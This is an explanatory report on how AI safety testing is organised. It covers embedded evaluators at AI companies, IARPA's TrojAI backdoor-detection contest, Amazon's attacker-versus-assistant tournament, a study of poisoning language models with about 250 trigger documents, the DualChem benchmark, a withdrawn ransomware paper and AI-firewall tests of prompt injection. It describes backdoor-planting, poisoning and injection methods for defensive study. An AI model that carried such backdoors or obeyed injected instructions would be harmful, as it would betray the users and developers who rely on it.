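In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would also admit evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

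This kind of access could solve several of the problems above. An evaluator inside the company could use the exact snapshot, search the training data for test questions, and see which safeguard blocked an attack.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish when negotiating the terms of reviews, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

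Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

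OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them source code, training data and intermediate versions of its models, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is far more access than university researchers normally get, but critics said it fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators couldn't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

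The publication rules will determine how much outsiders can check. Apollo's six-person team will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can use employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

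None of the four agreements is mainly about repeating published attacks or retesting published defences. Apollo and METR will look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce comes closest to checking existing results, because it will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

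## How universities, companies and governments run joint tests

Each AI company negotiates its terms with embedded evaluators in private. Other partnerships have a fuller public record of who paid, who supplied the models and computers, who kept the test material, who published, and what outsiders can now repeat. These partnerships include a US government contest, an Amazon tournament for universities, a joint experiment on poisoned training data, and a research agreement between a company and a government testing centre.

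### TrojAI's hidden models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that reads road signs. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model then works normally unless a stop sign has a yellow square on it.

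IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop software that detects backdoors. The software was intended for buyers who receive a finished model and have to decide whether to trust it without being able to see how its maker trained it.

IARPA paid one set of organisations to build the detectors and another to test them. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* names Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International as the main contractors, and their teams included researchers from many universities. NIST ran the tests with three other research laboratories.

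Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe how a detection round worked:

1. The testers trained a collection of models for one task, such as classifying images, and planted backdoors in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models so that teams could build and tune their detectors. NIST kept the others in two hidden groups, a test set and a holdout set.
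3. Each team packaged its detector with all the software it needed and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the detector on the test set, on an isolated machine with no internet connection. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it contained a backdoor.
5. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again about every 12 hours, and NIST used the holdout set to check whether they had tuned their detectors to the test set.

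NIST kept the hidden models from the teams because IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically, and people with access to the models might have solved the problem by inspecting each one themselves. Over the whole programme, the testers built 19,264 models, including image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### Scoring a detector

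NIST first used cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to how far each probability was from the truth. If the detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, the penalty is

−ln(*p*) if the model has a backdoor, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is clean

A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. Confident mistakes carry much larger penalties, 2.3 for answering 0.9 on a clean model and 6.9 for answering 0.999. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. This improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling models apart.

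NIST later switched its main score to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A detector that gave 0.02 for every backdoored model and 0.01 for every clean one would score 1, although its average cross-entropy would be about 2, much worse than guessing. ROC-AUC is a fairer measure than cross-entropy of how well a detector separates the two groups. But a buyer with a single model also needs to know which probability should count as an alarm, which ROC-AUC doesn't provide.

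### How results changed between rounds

The testers ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. Many detectors did well only in their own round. For example, the December detectors from Arm and the University of California, San Diego, did poorly on the August and February models. The team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers improved over time, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

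In the February round, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, so results on the published models alone would have been too optimistic. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, which suggests that teams hadn't worked out the test answers through repeated submissions.

NIST made later rounds harder by publishing fewer models to learn from. Teams had 1,000 in June 2020 but only 12 in the April 2024 round, which was on language models. Four teams still got a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 in that round.

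That result is weaker than it looks, partly because the hidden test set had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that caught all six might still miss up to 39% of similar backdoored models (the 95% upper bound). NIST couldn't afford to train language models from scratch, so it planted backdoors in existing public models. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection much easier, because a detector can compare the suspect model with the original.

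The backdoors in that round also worked at least 95% of the time when the trigger was present. The testers later tried the four perfect detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work every time. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

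### TrojAI's final findings

Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal numbers. It is fast and worked best on small models, when the team had similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the contest, especially as models got larger.

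False alarms were a problem throughout. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake this for a backdoor. Detectors built for one kind of task also needed a lot of work before they could handle another. The testers found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. They could make this comparison only because rival teams had submitted detectors to the same test.

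In its last year, TrojAI also tested ways to remove backdoors. A repair can damage a model, so NIST's main score, fidelity, multiplied the reduction in attack success by the share of ordinary performance that survived:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

ASR is the attack success rate. For clean models, which have no backdoor to remove, NIST set the first part to 1.

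In the final report's leaderboard for the October 2024 language-model round, the best fidelity was 0.52, but the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 hidden models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

Reese and colleagues consider the programme a success, and as its manager and participants they have an interest in saying so. But despite four perfect scores, they also report that complete removal is unsolved and that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete".

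The programme has been useful to outsiders. Reese told SIGNAL Media that its teams had produced more than 150 publications, and that the Alan Turing Institute, which wasn't a member, had used TrojAI data in its own research. Anyone could submit a detector to the leaderboard, but fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped.

### GARD's public testbed

DARPA's GARD programme focused more on tools that researchers could use themselves. It produced Armory, a public testbed for running attacks against defences, and other shared tools.

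An outsider can use an open testbed to repeat a test or design a new attack for a particular defence. TrojAI's leaderboard didn't offer this. Each round was a static test because NIST chose the hidden models before it received the detectors. However, developers can tune their defences to an open testbed, as they can to any public benchmark.

### Amazon's Nova AI Challenge

Amazon ran a tournament in which attackers could adapt to the defences they faced. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), the organisers' paper, describes the first edition, which focused on AI coding assistants. Amazon chose and funded ten university teams. Five built assistants, and the other five built automated attackers that tried to get those assistants to produce vulnerable code or help with cyberattacks.

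The attackers and assistants met in a series of tournaments, so developers could improve their attackers between tournaments. Their conversations ran over several turns, so an attacker could change its approach after a refusal. The defending teams all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Amazon had built for the contest.

To discourage assistants from refusing everything, Amazon also gave them ordinary requests on the same subjects and assessed how useful their answers were. One way to combine two such results is to multiply them, as TrojAI's fidelity score does. An assistant that blocked every attack but completed no ordinary tasks would then score zero, while one that blocked 90% of attacks and completed 80% of ordinary tasks would score 72%.

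In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* reported that the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had won among the defenders and Purdue University among the attackers. The Czech Technical University in Prague and NOVA University Lisbon came second.

These rankings depend on the opponents. Only four attackers and four defenders reached the finals, and the Czech Technical University team entered the finals in first place but finished second. Winning shows that an assistant did better than its rivals against a few attackers, but not how often a new attacker would succeed. Amazon also limited the contest to automated attacks because human testing is expensive, so the results don't cover attacks that only a skilled person would find.

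Amazon paid for nearly all of the Nova AI Challenge. According to the Czech weekly Technický týdeník, each team received $250,000 in support, including access to Amazon's cloud computers, and the winners received another $250,000. The sponsorship was the same for the 2026 edition. The University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* lists ten teams for that edition, including two returning champions. Amazon scheduled the finals for September and the announcement of the winners for October.

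The university teams have published some of their work. The Illinois team says that the data, model and code for its winning method, PurpCode, are open, so outsiders can test it. To repeat the tournament, they would also need the rival attackers and Amazon's tests. *RedCoder* (2025), which describes an automated attacker, acknowledges Amazon's feedback on the paper. Such feedback is normal in a sponsored project and doesn't show that Amazon could block publication.

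### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

A joint experiment can be much smaller than a contest. In October 2025, thirteen researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich published a study of backdoors that enter a model through its training data. Language models learn from huge amounts of public web text, so an attacker may be able to add poisoned documents to their training data by publishing them online.

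Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more text, so on that assumption the attacker would need more documents to poison them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

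Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. These are the results for the usual amount of text:

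| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Did 250 documents work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

Two hundred and fifty documents had a similar effect on all four models. If the effect depended on the percentage, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. One hundred documents did not work, so the threshold for this backdoor is probably between 100 and 250.

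The researchers then tested the idea with other models and backdoors. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also used fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples, to make Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For Llama, this held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

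These experiments provide some replication within the study. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the main experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, and Alexandra Souly of the UK institute ran most of the others. They were working on the same project, so this isn't independent replication.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial chatbot. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor only made it write gibberish. A more complex behaviour might take more documents. Companies also train their models further before release, to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive that training. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

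The team decided not to release code or data that could help attackers, so outsiders can't simply rerun the study, but the paper describes the poisoned documents well enough for another team to make its own. Many universities could run the smaller experiments. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, so the largest model needs about 470 times as much as the smallest. The researchers used publicly funded UK supercomputers, including one at the University of Birmingham for the Pythia experiments.

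### Scale AI's agreement with CAISSI

Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has a research agreement with the US government's AI testing centre at NIST. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreement, announced in February 2025, is a CRADA, a contract that lets a government laboratory and a company do research together. Under US law, the laboratory can contribute staff and equipment to a CRADA but can't pay its partner, so Scale presumably covers its own costs.

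The first joint benchmark from Scale and CAISSI, DualChem, came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Experts chose the questions, which Scale keeps secret, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

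Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

With 600 questions, the margin of error on the 67% figure is only about four percentage points, but its meaning is less clear. A model that answers more questions correctly is more useful to both honest and dangerous chemists. Scale says it wants to know how much a model helps a novice, but an exam score can't establish that. Researchers would need to compare what novices can do with and without the model.

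Scale's questions are also harder to keep secret than TrojAI's hidden models were. NIST ran the detectors on its own isolated machines, so the models never left its control. To test a model that runs on a company's computers, Scale has to send the questions there and trust the company not to train on them.

Outsiders can't repeat the test without the questions, and if they wrote their own, a different result would be hard to interpret.

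### When the sponsor chooses the question

The main objection to all these partnerships is that the funder can choose a convenient question and decide who studies it. Amazon chose the topic, the teams and the starting model for its tournament, and also ran the tests. Amazon scientists and security experts reviewed the applications for the 2026 edition, according to ACL's *Call for Proposals*. A university that wanted to study a different weakness, or a different company's assistant, would have needed other funding.

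A sponsor's choice of what to study can leave gaps even if nobody intends to hide anything. IARPA wanted to help buyers of finished models, so TrojAI did little work on finding poisoned documents in training data, the obvious defence against the attack that Souly and colleagues studied. Letting the sponsor choose can also be sensible. CAISSI chose chemistry for DualChem after Scale asked which national security risks to start with, and a government agency can probably answer that better than a testing company.

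One safeguard is to separate the people who build a system from those who test it. TrojAI did this well because NIST ran the tests and the contractors never saw the hidden models. In Amazon's tournament, universities built the systems, but Amazon, the sponsor, judged them.

Joint tests can also involve several sponsors with competing interests, as in the retest of twelve defences by researchers from rival companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest backed by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Contestants around the world attacked AI agents built on 22 models from eight companies, without knowing which model they were attacking. This made it harder for them to favour or target a particular company, though the organisers still decided which behaviours counted as harmful.

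Publication matters most when a result embarrasses the sponsor, so researchers need a written right to publish their conclusions. A university's involvement does not guarantee sound work. For example, a ransomware paper from MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security was withdrawn.

Partners can also include material that outsiders can check. Souly and colleagues used Pythia, whose developers have published its code and intermediate versions, alongside models that few others could afford to train. TrojAI published thousands of models. DualChem currently gives outsiders the least to check. Publishing a small sample of its questions, with the models' answers, would at least let other chemists judge whether the questions are good.

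### The four partnerships compared

| | TrojAI | Nova AI Challenge | Poisoning study | DualChem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Contest on hidden models | Tournament | Joint experiment | Formal research agreement |
| Who pays | IARPA | Amazon | The partners, with publicly funded UK computing | Scale and CAISSI, each probably covering its own costs |
| Who supplies models and computing | NIST and its partners build the models, and NIST runs the tests | Amazon supplies the starting model and cloud credits | The researchers train their own models and also use existing ones | AI companies supply the models, and Scale tests them |
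| Who holds the test data | NIST | Amazon holds the usefulness tests, and the attacking teams create the attacks | The researchers | Scale, for use with CAISSI |
| Who has published | Contractors, testers and outside users | Amazon and the university teams | All the partners together, without code or data that could help attackers | Scale |
| What outsiders can repeat | Work on the published models, and submissions to the leaderboard while it was open | The winning defence, but not the tournament | The method, with their own poisoned documents | Very little without the questions |

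## The withdrawn MIT Sloan and Safe Security ransomware paper

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025), a working paper on criminals' use of AI in ransomware attacks. They attributed 80.83% of the attacks they had recorded to groups that use AI. MIT Sloan took the paper down about six months later, after security specialists objected that it offered no evidence for that figure.

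The claim concerns criminals who use AI against ordinary computer networks, not attacks on AI systems or defenses of them, and there was no experiment to repeat. To show how common AI use is in such attacks, researchers need a count of real attacks and a way to tell which of them involved AI, but Siegel and colleagues had only the count.

### How the claim spread

Michael Siegel directs the research programme Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), and Sander Zeijlemaker is a research affiliate there. Vidit Baxi co-founded Safe Security and runs its internal security, and Sharavanan Raajah researches threats for the company.

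The researchers worded their main finding in two ways. In the body of the paper, they attributed 80.83% of the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the groups. In the summary, they wrote that AI "drives" 80% of attacks, a much stronger claim about the attacks themselves. A gang that once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note could count as a group that uses AI, even if it carried out all its attacks by hand.

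MIT CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025) repeated the stronger version of the claim, saying that researchers had been "able to determine" that AI now powers 80% of ransomware attacks. In September, SecureWorld's trade article *When Ransomware Meets AI* called AI the norm in ransomware. Mugglehead, another news site, attributed the findings to a "top-ranking school". MIT Sloan also promoted the paper in an article on its website, which various media outlets picked up, according to Techzine.

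### Criticism, removal and the authors' reply

In late October, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" on the social network Mastodon. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, he complained that the paper described almost every major group as using AI but gave no evidence. He also objected that it included Emotet, a malicious program that he said had not existed for many years. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, said he had laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methodology.

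Siegel and colleagues presented the REvil gang as an example of AI-powered ransomware because it set its demands according to each victim's finances. Gooding (2025), who writes for the security company Socket, quotes Beaumont's objection that there was nothing in the cited sources about REvil using AI for this. Beaumont also said that these ransomware groups were active before the generative AI boom.

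MIT had removed the paper by 3 November, when the website Pivot to AI published *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*. MIT Sloan replaced it with a note saying the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also gave its own article a more neutral title and removed the article's references to the paper.

Siegel said the team was working on an updated version as fast as possible. He said the paper's main points were the increasing use of AI in ransomware attacks, the need for a way to measure it, and the steps companies can take now to prepare. TechRadar took this to mean that the paper did not assert a definitive global percentage. But the full title includes "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and if researchers still need a way to measure AI use, the paper can't have measured it.

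No revised version seems to have appeared. In May 2026, the editor's note on Church's MIT Sloan article, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still described the paper as "being updated". MIT Sloan has not publicly said which parts it considers wrong.

### How the authors got 80.83%

Siegel and colleagues added up all the attacks by eight groups that they had labelled as AI users, and divided by a total of 2,811:

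(815 + 548 + 314 + 189 + 155 + 93 + 84 + 74) / 2,811 = 2,272 / 2,811 = 80.83%

The table lists the groups and the source cited for each.

| Group | Attacks | Source cited for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Website article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
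| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's report of one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's article on a group "powered by AI" |

Counting every attack by a labelled group assumes that the group used AI every time. A proper estimate would use this formula:

share = Σ (*n*ᵍ × *s*ᵍ) / *N*

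Here *n*ᵍ is the number of attacks by group *g*, *s*ᵍ is the share of those attacks that involved AI, and *N* is the number of attacks by all groups. Siegel and colleagues in effect set *s*ᵍ to 1 for each of the eight groups. If those groups had used AI in a tenth of their attacks, the result would have been 8%.

The total of 2,811 is also the wrong denominator for a share of all ransomware attacks. It equals the sum of the 2024 figures in another of the paper's tables, which covers only ten groups and labels all ten "AI associated". The 80.83% leaves out two of them, Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. If the table's label is right, the share should be 100%. Siegel and colleagues also write that the ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If that was true in 2024, there were about 3,500 attacks in all, and the other eight groups' share was about 65%.

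The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Siegel and colleagues say the 2,811 attacks cover 2024 in one place and 2023 to 2024 in another, but the ten-group table adds up to 5,562 for the two years. They also swap the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta between tables, which doesn't affect the sum.

The next table shows how much the result depends on which groups carry the label.

| Groups counted as AI users | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
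|---|---|---|
| All ten "AI associated" groups | 2,811 | 100% |
| The eight groups in the published figure | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| The eight without LockBit | 1,457 | 51.8% |
| The eight without the four that rely on government advisories | 565 | 20.1% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

None of these is a good estimate of how often criminals use AI. The last row is there because, judging by the titles, only the FunkSec source is about a group that already uses AI. The Akira article is a prediction about 2025, so it can't show what the group did in 2024.

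The eight groups also appear in a longer list of 29 criminal and state-backed groups, for which Siegel and colleagues cite a Microsoft report and a public list on GitHub. Those sources may support some of the labels, but the paper doesn't match the sources to individual groups.

### What the government advisories describe

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government body, publishes advisories on ransomware groups with the FBI and other partners. Gooding and Beaumont both say the CISA advisories cited in the paper do not mention AI.

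The two most important advisories describe the groups' methods in ways consistent with this. CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023) explains that LockBit's attackers rely on scripts and widely available tools, such as programs that scan a network, extract passwords or control a computer remotely. It dates from June 2023, so it can't cover anything LockBit did in 2024. FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024) describes how RansomHub's attackers get in through phishing emails, known software flaws and guessed passwords, then switch off antivirus programs and copy the victim's data. None of these steps requires AI, and the advisory doesn't mention AI when describing them.

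Siegel and colleagues cited the advisories as their evidence for labelling these groups, but an advisory that doesn't mention AI can't support that label. A group could still have used AI without the advisory mentioning it, because investigators may not be able to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a phishing email.

The LockBit advisory also shows why a label for a whole group is a poor guide to individual attacks. LockBit rents its software to outside criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. CISA says the affiliates are unconnected with one another and their methods vary a lot. In 2022, somebody also leaked the program for building LockBit 3.0, which let people outside the operation use it. Even firm evidence that one affiliate had used AI would therefore be a poor basis for conclusions about the rest of the 815 attacks.

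The counts are uncertain, and Siegel and colleagues do not give a source for them. Many published counts rely on the websites where gangs name their victims, but CISA warns that LockBit's sites leave out victims who paid promptly and may list others months after the attack. France's cybersecurity agency could neither confirm nor rule out a breach in about 13% of the LockBit alerts it handled.

Siegel and colleagues list 117 RansomHub attacks in 2023, but the FBI and CISA date the group's start to February 2024. The 2023 attacks may have been carried out under the software's earlier names, Cyclops and Knight, though the paper doesn't say so.

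### Three missing checks

The paper has no data on individual attacks. It gives a total of 314 attacks by Akira in 2024, but not who the victims were or what investigators found in any of the cases. To check the claim, an outsider would need at least a list of attacks with the evidence of AI use in each one.

The paper also has no rule for deciding what counts as AI use. Siegel and colleagues treat many ordinary features of ransomware as signs of AI. They write that LockBit 3.0 uses AI models to choose when to encrypt files, often at night or on weekends, but a person or a simple timer could do that. They give Conti's search for backup systems as an example of AI-powered reconnaissance and describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading attacks from 2017, as AI-powered. They attribute only "AI-like features" to Emotet but still include it under AI-powered ransomware.

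A stricter rule might count an attack as AI-enabled only if investigators had found AI-generated code, the criminals' chatbot logs, or similar evidence. Two people could then label each attack separately and mark unclear cases as unknown. Many cases would probably be unknown, but readers would at least see how little evidence there was.

The third missing check was effective outside review. Researchers often publish working papers before peer review to get comments, but this one got them only after MIT CAMS had been promoting the number for months. Gooding argues that MIT's name led readers to assume the paper had been peer reviewed. A reviewer who opened the CISA advisories could have found the main problem without special data.

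### Why nobody needed to replicate the study

Anyone can reproduce the 80.83% by adding the eight figures in the table and dividing by 2,811, but this only confirms the arithmetic. Replicating the study would require new data on hundreds of attacks and the definition of AI use that the paper lacks.

The critics could skip this because they were checking whether the cited sources supported the labels, not disputing the counts. They also knew enough about the groups to recognise claims that didn't make sense. Once the evidence for the largest groups failed these checks, there was no reason to believe the total.

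Beaumont said he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and others who investigate attacks agreed with him. That is good evidence that AI was not running most attacks from start to finish. It is weaker evidence about criminals who use AI to write emails or code beforehand, since this may leave no trace on the victim's network. Their criticism therefore does not establish the true percentage.

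Other reports from 2025 suggest that criminals made more limited use of AI. According to Gooding, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, described criminals using AI for phishing emails, cloned voices and faked videos, while AI-driven malware was still limited to controlled demonstrations. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that stolen passwords and software flaws were still the main ways attackers got in. It noted a rise in AI-generated phishing but gave no evidence that AI was orchestrating ransomware.

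Siegel's broader concern was still reasonable. Mugglehead refers to a case from August 2025 in which a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal data from dozens of victims, and Anthropic published a report on it. One case shows that criminals can use AI this way, but not how often they do.

Surveys can't settle that question either. Gooding cites a survey, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of 1,100 security leaders ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. That measures what respondents fear, and some of those fears may come from claims like the 80% figure.

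### Safe Security's interest in the result

Safe Security sells an AI-driven platform that estimates a company's risk from cyberattacks. The paper ends by urging companies to adopt AI to manage this risk, and cites a Safe Security web page to support automated risk assessment. *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* alleges that the company used the paper to promote an AI product it described as developed with MIT.

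The critics also pointed to financial and personal ties. Gooding says companies pay to join the CAMS consortium and collaborate on its working papers. Techzine reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board, which observers saw as a possible conflict of interest. Techzine does not name the professors, and the paper lists its two MIT authors as a research scientist and a research affiliate, so it isn't clear whether either of them was on the board.

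Siegel and colleagues named Safe Security on the title page as the employer of two of the authors, and Gooding accepts that an arrangement like this "isn't inherently unethical". But the paper has no statement about funding or board positions, so readers couldn't judge how close the relationship was. In the reply that TechRadar quotes, Siegel defends the paper's purpose but doesn't address these ties. Safe Security does not seem to have answered the criticism publicly.

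These ties don't show that anyone chose the number to sell a product. The authors may have failed to check their sources and believed that the groups used AI. A disclosure statement would have given readers a reason to look more closely, but the 80.83% figure would have been just as unsupported if every author had worked for MIT.

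## Independent tests of AI firewalls

Companies that buy AI security products often have only the seller's figures to judge them by. In March 2026, SecureIQLab (2026) and NSS Labs (2026), two commercial testing companies in Austin, Texas, announced that they would test AI firewalls, which filter a language model's inputs and outputs.

### How an AI firewall works

SecureIQLab's test plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), describes a typical AI firewall setup. An application, such as a customer-service assistant, collects the user's message and any documents the model needs, and sends them to the firewall. If the firewall detects no attack and no confidential data, it passes them to the model. The model's answer goes back through the firewall, which checks it for leaked data, harmful content and malicious code before the user sees it.

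Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* lists 17 AI firewalls, 12 of them commercial or cloud services. Sellers claim that their products prevent prompt injections, jailbreaks and leaks of personal data, as Radware does in *AI Security Solutions*. Some sellers also test their competitors' products. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters built into three large cloud platforms, but Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own filter.

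The name "AI firewall" can also refer to a network firewall that uses AI to spot attacks on ordinary computers. In September 2026, a Huawei product of this kind became one of the first to pass a Chinese standards laboratory's test of "AI firewalls", as the news site 东方网 reported in *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026). That result isn't evidence about filters for language models.

### SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios

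SecureIQLab's plan has 24 attack scenarios, divided into three layers, and eight scenarios that test for false alarms.

| Group | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | A prompt injection disguised by translation or unusual characters |
| Output | 13 | An attempt to get another user's data |
| Retrieval | 3 | A stored document containing hidden instructions |
| False alarms | 8 | A 16-digit number that isn't a payment card |

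Several of the false-alarm scenarios are harmless versions of the attacks. For example, one attack uses an enormous prompt to exhaust the system's computing power, and its harmless counterpart asks for a summary of a long contract. A firewall that blocked all long messages would stop the attack but would also wrongly block the summary request. Another harmless scenario asks the model to analyse malicious text without obeying it.

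Some of the other scenarios suit the product less well. One checks whether "the application properly encodes" code written by the model, and another checks whether database queries are safe to run. The application normally handles both, so a poor result could reflect SecureIQLab's test application rather than the firewall.

SecureIQLab installs each product with the seller's recommended settings and no special tuning, because many customers do the same. It then runs prepared attacks with automated scripts and has people try others by hand. The plan doesn't specify the number of attempts or whether the human testers study each product before attacking it. That matters because the filters in the 2025 retest of language-model defences did much worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones. One of those filters, Google's Model Armor, is among the 18 products SecureIQLab considered testing.

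SecureIQLab also doesn't publish its test prompts or the weight it gives each scenario. There are good reasons to keep the prompts secret, but publishing the weights and the number of attempts would help readers interpret the scores.

### OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS

SecureIQLab aligned its scenarios with two public frameworks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, including prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

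Alignment means each scenario corresponds to an entry in these frameworks. This helps buyers see which risks a test covers, but the labels don't distinguish a weak prompt injection from a strong one.

SecureIQLab's plan also maps only the first eight scenarios to the OWASP list, and it mixes two editions of that list. It puts oversized prompts under "Unbounded Consumption", a 2025 category, but floods of requests under "Model Denial of Service", a category from the earlier edition. These mistakes don't affect the attacks, but anyone who added up results by OWASP category would split similar failures between two headings.

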